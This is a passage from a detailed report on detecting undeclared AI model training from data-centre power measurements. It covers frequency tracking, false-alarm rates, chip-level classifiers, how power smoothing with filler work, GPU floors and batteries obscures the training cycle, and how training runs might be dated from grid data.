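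Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a slow drift to the simulated cadence to represent longer delays. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. The cadence drifts from its usual value and returns over roughly 50 steps. They varied the typical size of the drift from zero to 1.5 Hz, and the upper end is far more than an ordinary run would show.

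The inference signal combines a constant load at half of peak power with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, so it has no steady frequency. The fluctuations occur because serving software changes the group of requests it is processing at every step, and they grow and shrink over about five seconds as the mix of requests changes. New prompts add short pulses at random, every 12 seconds on average.

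Kimpson, Baker and Graham deliberately made this signal strong. It fluctuates more than training does in the frequency range they search, but its strongest frequency stands out only about a tenth as much. They also modeled it as one serving system, although thousands of independent servers would produce a much smoother total.

The detector then decides whether the site is running the inference it declared or is training a model. It calculates a score from five minutes of readings and reports training if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more training but cause more false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham set the threshold so that about 1% of the simulated inference recordings score above it.

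### Why a fixed frequency fails

A training run's repeating cycle can appear as a tall, narrow peak in the spectrum of the whole recording, but the peak is harder to detect if the cycle's frequency drifts. Five minutes of data can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, so a perfectly steady cycle would put nearly all its energy in one frequency bin. If the frequency drifts from 0.9 to 1.0 Hz during the recording, the same energy spreads over about 30 bins, and the peak falls toward the background level.

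One of the fixed-frequency tests in the study compared the spectrum's highest peak with its typical level. It detected 98% of runs that did not drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz. Another test required the cycle to stay in phase for the full five minutes. It never detected more than 3% of runs, because random variation in step length broke the phase even without drift.

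### Following a line that moves

The detector uses Viterbi tracking, a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists adopted to search for gravitational waves. It finds the best continuous path through a series of short spectra:

1. Cut the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. Compute the spectrum of each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
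3. Score each frequency by the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in that frame. A frequency with typical power scores 0, and one with 20 times as much scores 3.
4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the total score is as high as possible, after subtracting 1 point for every 0.0625 Hz of movement between frames.
5. Divide the total by the number of frames and compare it with the threshold, which was about 0.91.

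In symbols, if L(k, j) is the score of frequency number k in frame j, and N is the number of frames, the detector calculates

V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where the maximum is over all possible paths k₁, k₂, …, k_N.

This example uses invented numbers for three neighboring frequencies and four frames. Each cell contains the score, then the best total of any path that ends there.

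| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | −0.5 → −0.5 | 0.1 → 1.1 | 0.4 → 4.2 | 2.9 → **9.8** |
| 0.94 Hz | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.6 → 2.6 | 3.1 → **7.9** | 0.5 → 8.4 |
| 0.88 Hz | 3.0 → **3.0** | 2.8 → **5.8** | 0.2 → 6.0 | −0.4 → 6.5 |

A path reaching the cell at 0.94 Hz in frame 3 would have 4.8 points if it came from 0.88 Hz (5.8 minus 1 for moving), 2.6 if it stayed at 0.94 Hz, and 0.1 if it came from 1.00 Hz (1.1 minus 1 for moving). Adding the cell's own score of 3.1 to the highest of these, 4.8, gives a total of 7.9.

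The computer can discard the other two routes into that cell, because they would still be behind no matter what happened later. It therefore needs only one pass through the frames, instead of checking each of the roughly 10^49 possible paths through the full grid.

The highest total in the last frame is 9.8. Working backward from there gives the path in bold, which climbs from 0.88 Hz to 1.00 Hz and averages 2.45 points per frame. The best fixed frequency, 0.88 Hz, averages only 1.4, and its average would keep falling in a longer recording as the line moved further from it.

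Inference also produces peaks, but at unrelated frequencies from one frame to the next. Suppose the highest scores in four frames are 1.2 at 0.88 Hz, 1.1 and 0.8 at 1.00 Hz, and 0.9 at 0.88 Hz. The scores along a path through all four total 4.0, but the penalties for its two jumps between frequencies cancel them, leaving zero. Some other path always scores slightly higher, so inference rarely scores zero. The study's sample inference recording scored 0.73, not far below the threshold.

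### Detection rates and the meter they require

With 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the tracker detected every training run at drifts up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A benchmark test that used the average spectra of both kinds of site, supplied in advance, detected every run at every drift, so a better tracker could gain at most four percentage points. An operator can lower the detection rate by deliberately disguising a run, but this requires extra compute.

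The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. When each reading was averaged over one second, the rate fell to 32%, even at 20 readings a second, because a 1 Hz cycle cancels out over a full second.

Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing, which makes cadences between 1 and 1.5 Hz show up at false, lower frequencies, where the tracker can still follow them as a line. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. A PMU is fast enough with or without such a filter, but SCADA is too slow. Some utilities may therefore already own a suitable instrument, if it measures the site's own connection.

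### What the simulation leaves open

All of these recordings came from a simulator. The part that simulates training has some support because Ko and Zhu took its main numbers from published measurements, but they could not check it against records from whole facilities, which companies keep private. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote the part that simulates inference themselves and have not compared it with measured power. They plan a study with real GPUs and an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

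The simulated site is also simpler than a real one. In the main tests, everything except the computing draws constant power, so no pumps, fans or chillers cycle in the background. The site also has no battery or other storage to smooth the load the meter records.

These simplifications affect the false-alarm rate most. The threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate for the simulated inference, but the rate would differ at a real site whose load fluctuates differently. An inspector could instead set the threshold from recordings of the site made when it was certainly not training, but a utility has no independent way to identify those times.

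### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% applies to each five-minute recording, and a day contains 288 recordings. A site that never trains a model would therefore cause about three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01), or about 1,050 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.99^288, or 5.5%.

The 1% figure is rough. In the main tests, the threshold let through at most 2 of the 200 inference recordings. A standard 95% interval for 2 out of 200 is 0.3% to 3.6%, so the true rate could be from one to ten false alarms a day.

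Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. Combining recordings works better, since a large run lasts for days to months. If the detector catches 96% of a run's recordings, it will raise about 276 alarms in a day, compared with about three at an inference site. An inspector could wait for ten alarms in one day, which an inference site would reach on about one day in 1,300 if errors are independent.

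Kimpson, Baker and Graham use a more flexible rule that lets the inspector stop at any time. For each recording, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference recordings that score at least as high. They turn this into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiply the factors from successive recordings. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000.

Without training, the factor averages about 1, and the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%. An ordinary inference recording with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. A recording with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so five of those in a row are enough to pass 1,000. The smallest possible p is 1/5,001, which gives a factor of 35. Two such factors multiply to 1,250, so a very clear training run could set off the alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the alarm went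 off three times.

The guarantee depends on errors being independent from one recording to the next. A chiller that cycles steadily at 0.5 Hz can trigger the detector in every recording, so evidence of training would build up as it would during a real run, and longer observation would make the inspector more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Loads with the same rhythm

An appendix to the study tests this problem directly. It uses three classifiers that consider more of the recording than the tracker's score, such as how regular the cycles are and how well their shapes match. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference without a single error. They also labeled each of these non-training loads as training, in at least 97% of recordings:

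- a job that performs every part of a training step and then discards the update
- a job that computes gradients but never updates a model
- non-AI software that alternates between heavy and light computation
- a power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, at 0.9 Hz

The 97% figure partly reflects the test's design. The simulator uses the same signal for real training and for the job that discards its updates, so no classifier could separate them. It models the non-AI software as the training signal with softer edges. The test therefore shows that look-alikes would cause false alarms, but not how common look-alikes are at real sites.

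More elaborate software cannot solve this, because any detector will give the same answer for two loads with the same power record.

Some power fluctuations that resemble training should matter less at a large site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in the power of a single NVIDIA A100, caused by the card's own power management. Controllers on separate cards are not synchronized, so with 10,000 cards their combined cycle is a hundred times weaker relative to training than it is on one card. Fluctuations from equipment that serves a whole building, such as a UPS or cooling controls, do not weaken in this way.

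Gravitational-wave researchers keep a catalog of the frequencies their own instruments produce and discard signals that match. An inspector could build a similar catalog for each data center, but would need access to its equipment. Recording the site before its servers start work would not be enough, because the A100's frequency component appeared only when the card's load was changing.

Inference is the most important load to distinguish from training, because AI companies run so much of it. The steady cycle that Wang and colleagues measured on individual servers had a period close to the time needed to answer one request. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 128-token answer takes 2.6 seconds, so the cycle has a frequency of 0.39 Hz, which is inside the search range. A 512-token answer takes about ten seconds, which puts the main frequency well below the range.

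For such a cycle to appear at the site's meter, many servers would have to stay in step. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which describes a method for generating realistic inference loads, treats synchronization between devices as one factor in a facility's demand. Thousands of servers running a bulk job are more likely to stay in step than servers handling requests from independent users.

### Training outside the search range

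The detector can also miss training whose steps are too slow, because it doesn't search below 0.3 Hz, or one step every 3.3 seconds. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for training loads. The most common cycle at Dominion's data center, 0.2 Hz, would also have been below the detector's limit.

A slow run might still produce a line inside the range, at a multiple of its cadence. For a square wave that spends 80% of each step at high power, the component at twice the cadence is about 80% as large as the main one. A run with five-second steps would put a strong line at 0.4 Hz. The tracker might find that line, but an analyst could mistake it for the cadence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not test cadences this low. They suggest extending the search to lower frequencies, which requires longer frames, since a 16-second frame holds only three five-second steps.

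Reinforcement learning is harder to identify. In this form of post-training, the model generates answers, a program evaluates them, and the training software updates the model. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the answers vary in length, so the amount of work varies from step to step. The resulting cycle, which the simulations did not include, may be too irregular to form a clear line.

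This kind of training can use a lot of energy. In an example from the same paper, post-training the reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3 32B used 17 times as much data center energy as post-training the instruction-tuned version. Most of the extra energy went to generating answers, the same activity as inference.

### Accuracy at the chip

Classifiers using measurements taken at the chip have reached accuracies of 97% and above. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier labelled each recording as training, inference or non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data.

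Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. Memory speed probably limits this part of the step, so the chip's power dips briefly in a way that it does not during inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the chips' built-in counters only once a second and separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They did about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, using up to eight GPUs at a time. A facility meter read once a second did badly in the simulations because that rate is too slow to follow the training cycle. The chip counters work at the same rate because they measure eight other quantities besides power, including memory use, temperature and data traffic to and from the chip.

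The false-positive rate was 3.06%, mostly measured on 30-second windows. At that rate, a single GPU that never trained would cause about 88 false alarms a day. Alarms are also less reliable when training is rare. More than 60% of the test runs were training, but if training made up only 1% of the work on a cloud provider's chips, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

In the November 2026 study of supply current, Kimpson tested a signature monitor that had learned only the declared work of one H200: idling, reading prompts and generating tokens. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. An alarm began only when three of five successive windows were flagged. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, three or more would be flagged in about one of every 100,000 groups of five. The study's windows overlapped, so the rule reduced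 false alarms by less than this calculation implies.

On the test day, this monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The monitor was tested on so little inference that the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. An alarm meant only that the work differed from the declaration, and the monitor stayed in alarm almost continuously during non-AI computing.

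The same work sometimes looked different from day to day. A reference that Kimpson built from one short session wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. References recorded over several days did much better.

### Why chip-level accuracy does not carry over

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, which sits on a GPU's cable, responds only to changes faster than 34 Hz, while PMUs on the grid are reliable only for much slower changes. The researchers' classifier still worked well when they kept only one in 256 readings, but that left 39,000 readings a second. A faster grid meter would not recover much of this detail, because the site's power supplies smooth it out.

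The grid meter also records only the combined power of every chip on the site. One GPU among 100,000 accounts for about 0.001% of the computing load, so undeclared training on a few chips would disappear in the total. Data other than power helps identify training at the chip level, but the meter doesn't record it. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and they too used network traffic and chip activity as well as power.

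The step cycle is much clearer in a site's power draw than in a single chip's. On a single A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that it changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, because one card has no other cards to wait for. A result from one GPU, whether poor or as good as 97% accuracy, therefore does not prove whether a facility meter would work.

### Comparing several sites

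A grid operator can compare power demand across many sites, which a probe on one chip cannot do. If one training run spans several data centers, their demand may rise and fall together. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that uses only power measurements to detect whether the swings at different facilities are related. It runs in real time on a small, inexpensive computer.

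*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes a similar check using the slower readings that control rooms already collect. The check calculates how much of the variation in load across a group of substations follows a single shared pattern. For three substations of similar size whose loads vary independently, the expected share is one-third, and it approaches 1 as the loads move together. The method needs no labeled examples of AI training.

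SCADA readings from different substations may be taken seconds apart, which would obscure a one-second cycle shared across sites. The index is probably better suited to slower shared changes, such as when a run starts, stops or saves a checkpoint at every site. Heat waves, daily user traffic and voltage disturbances can also move the demand of several data centers together, so an operator would have to rule those out before attributing the pattern to a training run.

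## How power smoothing changes what is visible

Detectors have so far been tested mostly on unsmoothed loads, but some of the largest new sites now smooth the power they draw from the grid. Microsoft's Fairwater data centers combine three methods, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025): extra workloads that run when activity falls, power thresholds that the GPUs enforce themselves, and on-site energy storage. The paper by Choukse and colleagues covers the same three. The companies present them as ordinary reliability engineering, meant to protect generators and the sites' own equipment. Each method changes the load record differently, so what an observer can still recognize depends on which ones a site uses.

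### Extra work in the quiet phases

Software is the quickest smoothing method to deploy. While the training job waits, a second program on each GPU runs throwaway calculations, usually matrix multiplications, and stops when the job resumes. This keeps power near its level during the computing phase. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that engineers named the setting for this dummy work "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1".

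The hard part is timing the filler, and the standard power readings from a GPU can arrive tens of milliseconds late. If the filler starts late, the power has already dropped, and if it stops late, it slows the training. Firefly, the version that Choukse and colleagues tested, slowed the main job by less than 5%, but Oracle considers even 5% too much on a run that lasts hundreds of days.

Oracle's program repeatedly sends the GPU an almost empty task and times it. The task finishes almost at once if the GPU is idle, but waits behind the training work if the GPU is busy. The program adds filler work when the task time is below one threshold and stops when it is above another, reacting in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle demonstrates this on a synthetic workload and describes the slowdown as minimal, but gives no figure.

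The best evidence from a large cluster comes from Meta. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Meta smooths the power draw with a filler program that runs all the time, because starting it on demand would have required major changes to the training software and the site's power readings were too slow to trigger it. The filler times its own instructions and stops using any part of the chip where they slow down, since the slowdown means training needs that part. It can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and reduces training performance by less than 3%.

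Meta reports that the filler completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spanning a whole region. It supports this with a chart but gives no figure for any remaining ripple. A ripple too small to see in a chart can still stand out in a frequency spectrum.

Filler wastes electricity. Jensen and colleagues calculate that wasting 5% of the power of a 30 MW cluster costs about $1.3 million a year. Wasting the same share at a 1 GW cluster would cost about $44 million a year, in line with the "tens of millions" that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give. Choukse and colleagues warn that a fault in the filler can also crash the training job on the same GPU, and that a cloud company needs its customer's help to install and tune the filler.

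Google instead smooths the power use of its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip. The compiler finds the synchronization points and rebalances the work around them. In 2025, Google reported that the method had negligible overhead but had not yet been applied to the start and end of a job.

### Power limits inside the chip

NVIDIA's GB200 can smooth its own power. The developer or the cloud provider loads a profile onto each GPU, and three of its settings matter most here:

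- **Ramp rates** limit how many watts per second the GPU's power may rise or fall.
- **The power floor** is a minimum that the GPU keeps drawing while a job is active, even when it has nothing to compute.
- **The stop delay** is how long the GPU stays at the floor after work stops, before it starts to ramp down.

NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, a page of programming documentation, lists eight settings per profile. Two sites with identical chips could therefore produce quite different load records if their settings differ.

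Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200s with an artificial square-wave load and a floor of 65% of rated power. The recording shows the gradual rise, the floor, the delay and the gradual fall. In a separate simulation using the power trace of a real training job, a 90% floor increased energy use by 10.5%.

Even at the highest setting, a GPU's power draw may still swing by 20% of its rating, because the floor cannot exceed 90% of rated power and brief peaks can reach at least 110%. In the paper's example, a 100 MW job could not meet a utility's limit of 10 MW on such swings. For the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips rated at 700 W, the same calculation gives a possible swing of 15.6 MW at the grid connection, down from 66.7 MW. Dominion's instruments clearly recorded a swing of 10 to 15 MW, so a cycle of that size would probably still be visible near a site that relied on the floor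 alone.

The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA engineers, call its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU. Oracle says the built-in features of some newer NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use. It cites this as a reason not to rely on them long term, and adds that hardware remedies can be expensive, slow to roll out and hard to validate across a fleet. Neither source publishes wear data. An operator worried about wear might switch the feature on only when a utility insists. The cycle in a site's load could then fade and return even if the training did not change.

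NVIDIA explains that in its newer GB300 racks, a controller caps the GPUs' power at the start of a job and raises the cap gradually. If the GPUs later fall idle, a power burner holds their draw constant in case the job resumes. If it does, the burner switches off at once. Otherwise, the burner lowers the draw at a rate the grid can tolerate. Capacitors in the rack's power supplies store a small amount of energy to smooth fast fluctuations while the job runs.

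### Storing energy instead of burning it

Suppose a site's demand swings by 60 MW once a second and spends equal time at the high and low levels. To hold the grid draw at the average, a battery or other store has to supply 30 MW for half a second and then absorb 30 MW for the next half second:

30 MW × 0.5 s = 15 MJ, or about 4 kWh

That is very little energy, but 30 MW is a lot of power, so the power rating is by far the harder requirement to meet. Tesla's Megapack 2 XL, a container-sized battery, delivers 2 MW and stores 4 MWh. The site would need 15 of them, which together would store 60 MWh, more than 14,000 times the energy of one cycle.

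The cycle repeats 86,400 times a day, so 360 MWh passes through the battery daily. If the battery loses a tenth of the energy that goes in, the losses average 1.7 MW. Filling the low phases with dummy work would take an extra 30 MW on average. Storage therefore uses much less electricity than dummy work, but the operator has to pay for the equipment.

Smoothing slower changes requires storing more energy. With five-second steps, the store would have to hold 75 MJ. To make the 60 MW load fade evenly over ten minutes after a job ended, it would have to absorb 5 MWh, about 1,200 times as much as in the one-second cycle. It would also have to absorb 60 MW at first, twice the power needed for that cycle. This is why Choukse and colleagues would use storage in each rack to smooth the cycle and the GPU's own controls to smooth the start and end of a run.

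The capacitors in a GB300 rack hold 65 joules per GPU. Jensen and colleagues say they can handle changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds, which is about how long 65 joules would power a GPU drawing 1,100 W. Completely smoothing a 600 W swing that repeats every second would take 150 joules per GPU in each half-cycle, so the capacitors could reduce the swing by at most 43%, or 9% with five-second steps. NVIDIA measured one power shelf during a language-model training job and found that peak grid draw fell by 30% and most of the fast fluctuation disappeared. A job with longer steps would probably benefit less.

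Batteries can cover those longer steps. EasyRider, a Stanford design by Jensen and colleagues, puts a battery and a filter for the fastest changes at each rack. They built a 10 kW prototype and tested it on two power traces, one based on the published production trace and one from a small language model on two old GPUs. The prototype's draw from the supply never changed by more than 10% of its rated power per second. Its parts cost $3,500, so equipping 100 MW at the same price per kilowatt would cost $35 million. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote $38 to $80 million for a 100 MW, two-hour battery that serves a whole site.

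xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis has site batteries of this kind. Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a slide deck for ERCOT, lists load smoothing as one of their two uses there and puts the site at 200,000 GPUs and about 250 MW. BigDATAwire (2025) reported 150 MW of Megapacks alongside 150 MW of grid supply, but described the batteries as backup power. The deployment is well documented, but its effect on the load is not.

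Tesla, which sells the batteries, says they can remove more than 70% of the variation and that real tests have gone beyond 25 MW. Its slides do not name the test site. They also quote Elon Musk, who in August 2024 described power shifts of 10 to 20 MW several times a second at Memphis. A 70% reduction would leave shifts of 3 to 6 MW.

A site battery works less well on fast changes because its controller must measure a change before responding. Tesla adds a control method that makes the battery resist sudden changes without waiting for a measurement. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes pairing the battery with a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but can respond quickly. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still describes high-performance control of such batteries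 as an open problem.

### What is left of the step cycle

EasyRider's design makes it possible to estimate what a good rack battery would leave behind. The battery system acts as a filter that passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. If the supply may change by a fraction β of the rack's rating per second, the cutoff frequency is β ÷ 2π, and a cycle of frequency f keeps this share of its size:

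1 ÷ √(1 + (2πf ÷ β)²)

The prototype has a β of 0.1, which puts the cutoff at 0.016 Hz. Its separate filter for fast changes has almost no effect at 1 Hz or below. The table applies the formula to a sine wave that swings 24.9 MW above and below its average, the size of the main line in the example of 100,000 H100s. These results are extrapolated from a 10 kW device.

| Cycle length | Share that remains | Size at the grid, each way |
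|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6% | 0.4 MW |
| 5 seconds | 7.9% | 2.0 MW |
| 22 seconds | 33% | 8.2 MW |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 24.8 MW |

Filler work also leaves a trace, because it starts slightly late. If it takes 5 milliseconds to start in each one-second step and then matches the training load exactly, the power record contains a 66.7 MW dip lasting 0.5% of every step. The formula for the height of the main line gives a 1 Hz wave of about 0.7 MW above and below the average. Any mismatch between the filler's power and the job's would add to this wave.

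A utility engineer looking at a chart of a site's demand would probably miss a wave of half a megawatt, though it might still appear as a peak in a frequency spectrum. A filter such as EasyRider's also weakens the computing load's random fluctuations at nearby frequencies by almost the same factor, so the peak keeps most of its height relative to them. Sources the filter does not affect, such as cooling equipment, other customers on the same power line and noise in the meter, could still hide the peak. No published recording shows how large those are compared with the remaining peak at a smoothed training site.

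Operators can also weaken the cycle by changing when jobs start. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) describes a method that delays the start of some jobs so that their cycles partly cancel. The method needs no extra storage and does not interrupt running jobs, but it does not work at a site that runs a single large job.

### Pauses, ramps and the average level

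The longer the chips pause to save a checkpoint, the more visible the pause remains after smoothing. With EasyRider's settings, when the rack's power drops, the power drawn from the supply falls gradually, completing a fraction 1 − e^(−t/10) of the drop after t seconds. A one-second pause would therefore show about 10% of its original depth, and a 30-second pause about 95%. Published accounts differ on how long a save takes. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say it typically lasts a few milliseconds, too short for a utility to notice, while Wang and colleagues saw a distinct plateau at low power.

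Filler and power floors can hide longer pauses because they can keep power draw up for as long as the operator allows. They could also hide a crash if the job resumes before the stop delay runs out. Choukse and colleagues measured this delay on the GB200, but its effect on a real crash is an inference.

Smoothing stretches the start and end of a run without removing them. In the EasyRider test, the job stopped abruptly, but the power drawn from the supply fell over tens of seconds. In the GB200 test, power also ramped gradually at both ends. A utility's control room could follow a site's change from idle to full load more easily than before, because its instruments take more readings during a slow ramp. A flat stretch followed by a straight decline at a fixed rate might indicate that the power burner was in use. An operator can avoid the final drop by starting another job immediately.

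Power smoothing obscures a site's average demand less than any other feature of its load. A two-hour battery cannot supply a site for weeks, so months of high demand will appear on the bill whatever equipment is behind the meter. Filler and power floors raise the average, by 10.5% in the simulation, so some of the billed energy does no training. Storage raises it only by the energy it loses. However, a smoothed training run and a large inference service both look flat from one second to the next. They may still differ over a day, if the service's demand follows its users' habits and nobody uses batteries to shift it.

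Site batteries could also hide load transfers. Tesla proposes that when a voltage dip makes a data center switch to its UPS, the battery should start charging about 30 milliseconds after the voltage recovers and draw the power that the data center had been drawing. The utility's meter would then record almost no drop in load. Tesla's example is a modeled 150-millisecond fault, not a real event.

### Where a meter would have to sit

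At a site like Colossus, the battery is connected in parallel with the data center, and the utility's meter records the sum of the two. One extra meter, on the battery or on the cable to the data center, would let an inspector recover the full training cycle.

The unsmoothed load is harder to measure when the storage is inside the racks. The capacitors sit within the power supply, which converts the grid's alternating current to direct current for the chips. NVIDIA's *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*, the Chinese edition of its GB300 post, describes measurements on both sides of the power supply. The alternating current going in was smooth, while the direct current coming out had the same spikes as in a rack without storage. An inspector would therefore have to measure on the chip side of the power supply, closer to the chips than *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes.

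A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,400 racks of 72. Since every rack in a synchronized job follows the same power cycle, meters on a few racks might be enough to show how often the cycle repeats, but they would not show how many other racks were taking part.

A site's existing meters may be too slow to capture rapid power swings. At Meta, the power supplies in each rack average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system collects a value every few seconds, according to Ardestani and colleagues. That record would not show a one-second cycle even if the load were unsmoothed. Choukse and colleagues propose a much faster system that would continuously analyze the frequencies in a data center's power and slow the job if a dangerous one appeared. Its logs would be very useful to an inspector, but the operator would own them.

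Filler and power floors hide the original power cycle from a meter on any cable, because the GPU itself draws the extra power. An inspector would have to ask the operator which smoothing settings were on, or tell filler from training by finer electrical detail, which a fast probe on a GPU's supply cable might pick up.

### Tests on smoothed loads

The simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham come closest to testing detection on smoothed loads. In one set, they raised the power in each waiting phase partway toward the computing level, much as filler or a power floor would. The tracker found every run at every setting they tried. It also found every run when they replaced the sharp edges of the cycle with gradual ramps of up to a second, because the main frequency remained.

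Suppressing a band of frequencies around the cadence gave a different result. Removing half of the signal in that band lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% of it, in a band centered between 1.0 and 1.2 Hz, lowered the rate to between 45 and 63%.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The simulated meter's noise was only about 0.5% of the average reading, so it did little to obscure even a faint cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also did not test storage large enough to flatten the load, or a combination of smoothing methods like the one Microsoft uses at Fairwater. A more direct test would be to record the same training job at the grid connection with smoothing on and then off, and run the detector on both recordings. The companies that own the equipment could do this at little cost.

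## Dating a training run and estimating its size

Showing that a site trained a model, finding when the run began and ended, and estimating how much computation it used require different evidence. A power cycle at the right frequency supports the claim that training took place. The simulated detector needs only five minutes of this cycle, but five minutes isn't enough to date the run. That requires a long record, though one as coarse as billing data may be enough. Estimating the computation requires the total energy used and facts about the chips that grid meters don't record.

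### Starts, stops and changes of cadence

The simplest sign that a training run has started is a sustained rise in the site's average demand. A meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes would date the rise to within 15 minutes, but the rise shows only when the chips became busy. Operators test new hardware at full load before they use it, and a developer may count the run from its last successful launch, after several failed ones, so an honest developer's dates could easily differ from the meter's by days.

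If one job follows another directly, average demand may not change at all, and only the cadence would show that a new run had started. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a run's basic cadence depends on the model's size, the batch size (how much data each step processes), the way the work is divided among chips, the network and the hardware. A cadence that holds for weeks therefore suggests a single job, and a lasting change suggests a new one. Both conclusions have competitors:

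| Change in the load | What it could mean for dating | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average demand rises and stays high | A run began | Tests of new hardware, growth in inference, work moved from another feed |
| One cadence lasts for weeks | A single run continued | A control circuit or cooling equipment |
| The cadence changes but average demand does not | A new model | A larger batch, different training software, a repaired slow chip |
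| Demand drops, then the same cadence returns | A run paused | Maintenance on the site's equipment, a load transfer |
| The cycle disappears | A run ended | Work moved to another feed, power smoothing switched on |

When the cadence changes, average demand can help narrow down the cause. If a developer doubles the batch size on the same chips, each step takes about twice as long, so a cadence of 0.8 Hz falls to about 0.4 Hz while average demand barely changes. Doubling the number of chips while keeping the batch size the same would shorten the steps and roughly double the demand. Either pattern could occur with the same model or a new one.

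A slow chip can also change the cadence within a run. The paper cites a production cluster where such slowdowns lasted for the whole job. Replacing the slow part would change the cadence abruptly. Temperature has a smaller effect, shifting training speed by only 1 to 2% over a day.

Interruptions might help with dating. Large runs stop often, as Llama 3's did, and a job that restarts on the same chips should return to nearly the same cadence. A pump or a control circuit, by contrast, might keep cycling through the stops. If the cadence is the same before and after a long gap, a single run probably continued after maintenance or a load transfer. This method is untested, and it would work only where the meter is fast enough and smoothing has left some of the cycle. Dominion's year of data includes several long-lasting cadences to try it on, but there is no public job log to check the results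 against.

### Studies that begin with the dates

Two studies have matched known AI activity to grid data. Both began with dates from public sources and then looked for an effect, so neither worked out training dates from the grid. Neither had load data from a data center.

In a master's thesis at Columbia University, *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, Choi (2026) studied three Google models using hourly emissions and output data from fossil-fuel power plants. Choi believes that Google trained GLaM and PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma, and at least part of Gemini 1.0 in Council Bluffs, Iowa. To find the plants most likely to respond to each data center's demand, Choi used wholesale electricity prices, which differ between places when transmission lines are congested. If congestion moves the prices at a plant and near the data center in the same way, the plant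 and the data center are probably close electrically. Choi compared these plants with a weighted mix of distant plants that had followed a similar trend before training began.

Choi inferred the training dates from company announcements and press reports. Google published GLaM in December 2021 and PaLM in April 2022, and in May 2022 it announced a cluster in Oklahoma large enough to have trained PaLM. Choi therefore took November 2021 to February 2022 as the training period. For Gemini, company statements and press reports suggested training between January and September 2023, but the analysis uses May to August. If training started in January, the "before" period includes four months of it.

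In the months with a statistically significant effect, carbon dioxide emissions from each nearby coal plant were about 105,000 to 160,000 tonnes higher than expected. Gas plants showed no comparable increase. The coal result comes from two plants in Oklahoma and three in Iowa, and its timing is unclear. On a logarithmic scale, the effect in Oklahoma was clearest in December 2021, but in tonnes, it was significant in November, January and February and not in December.

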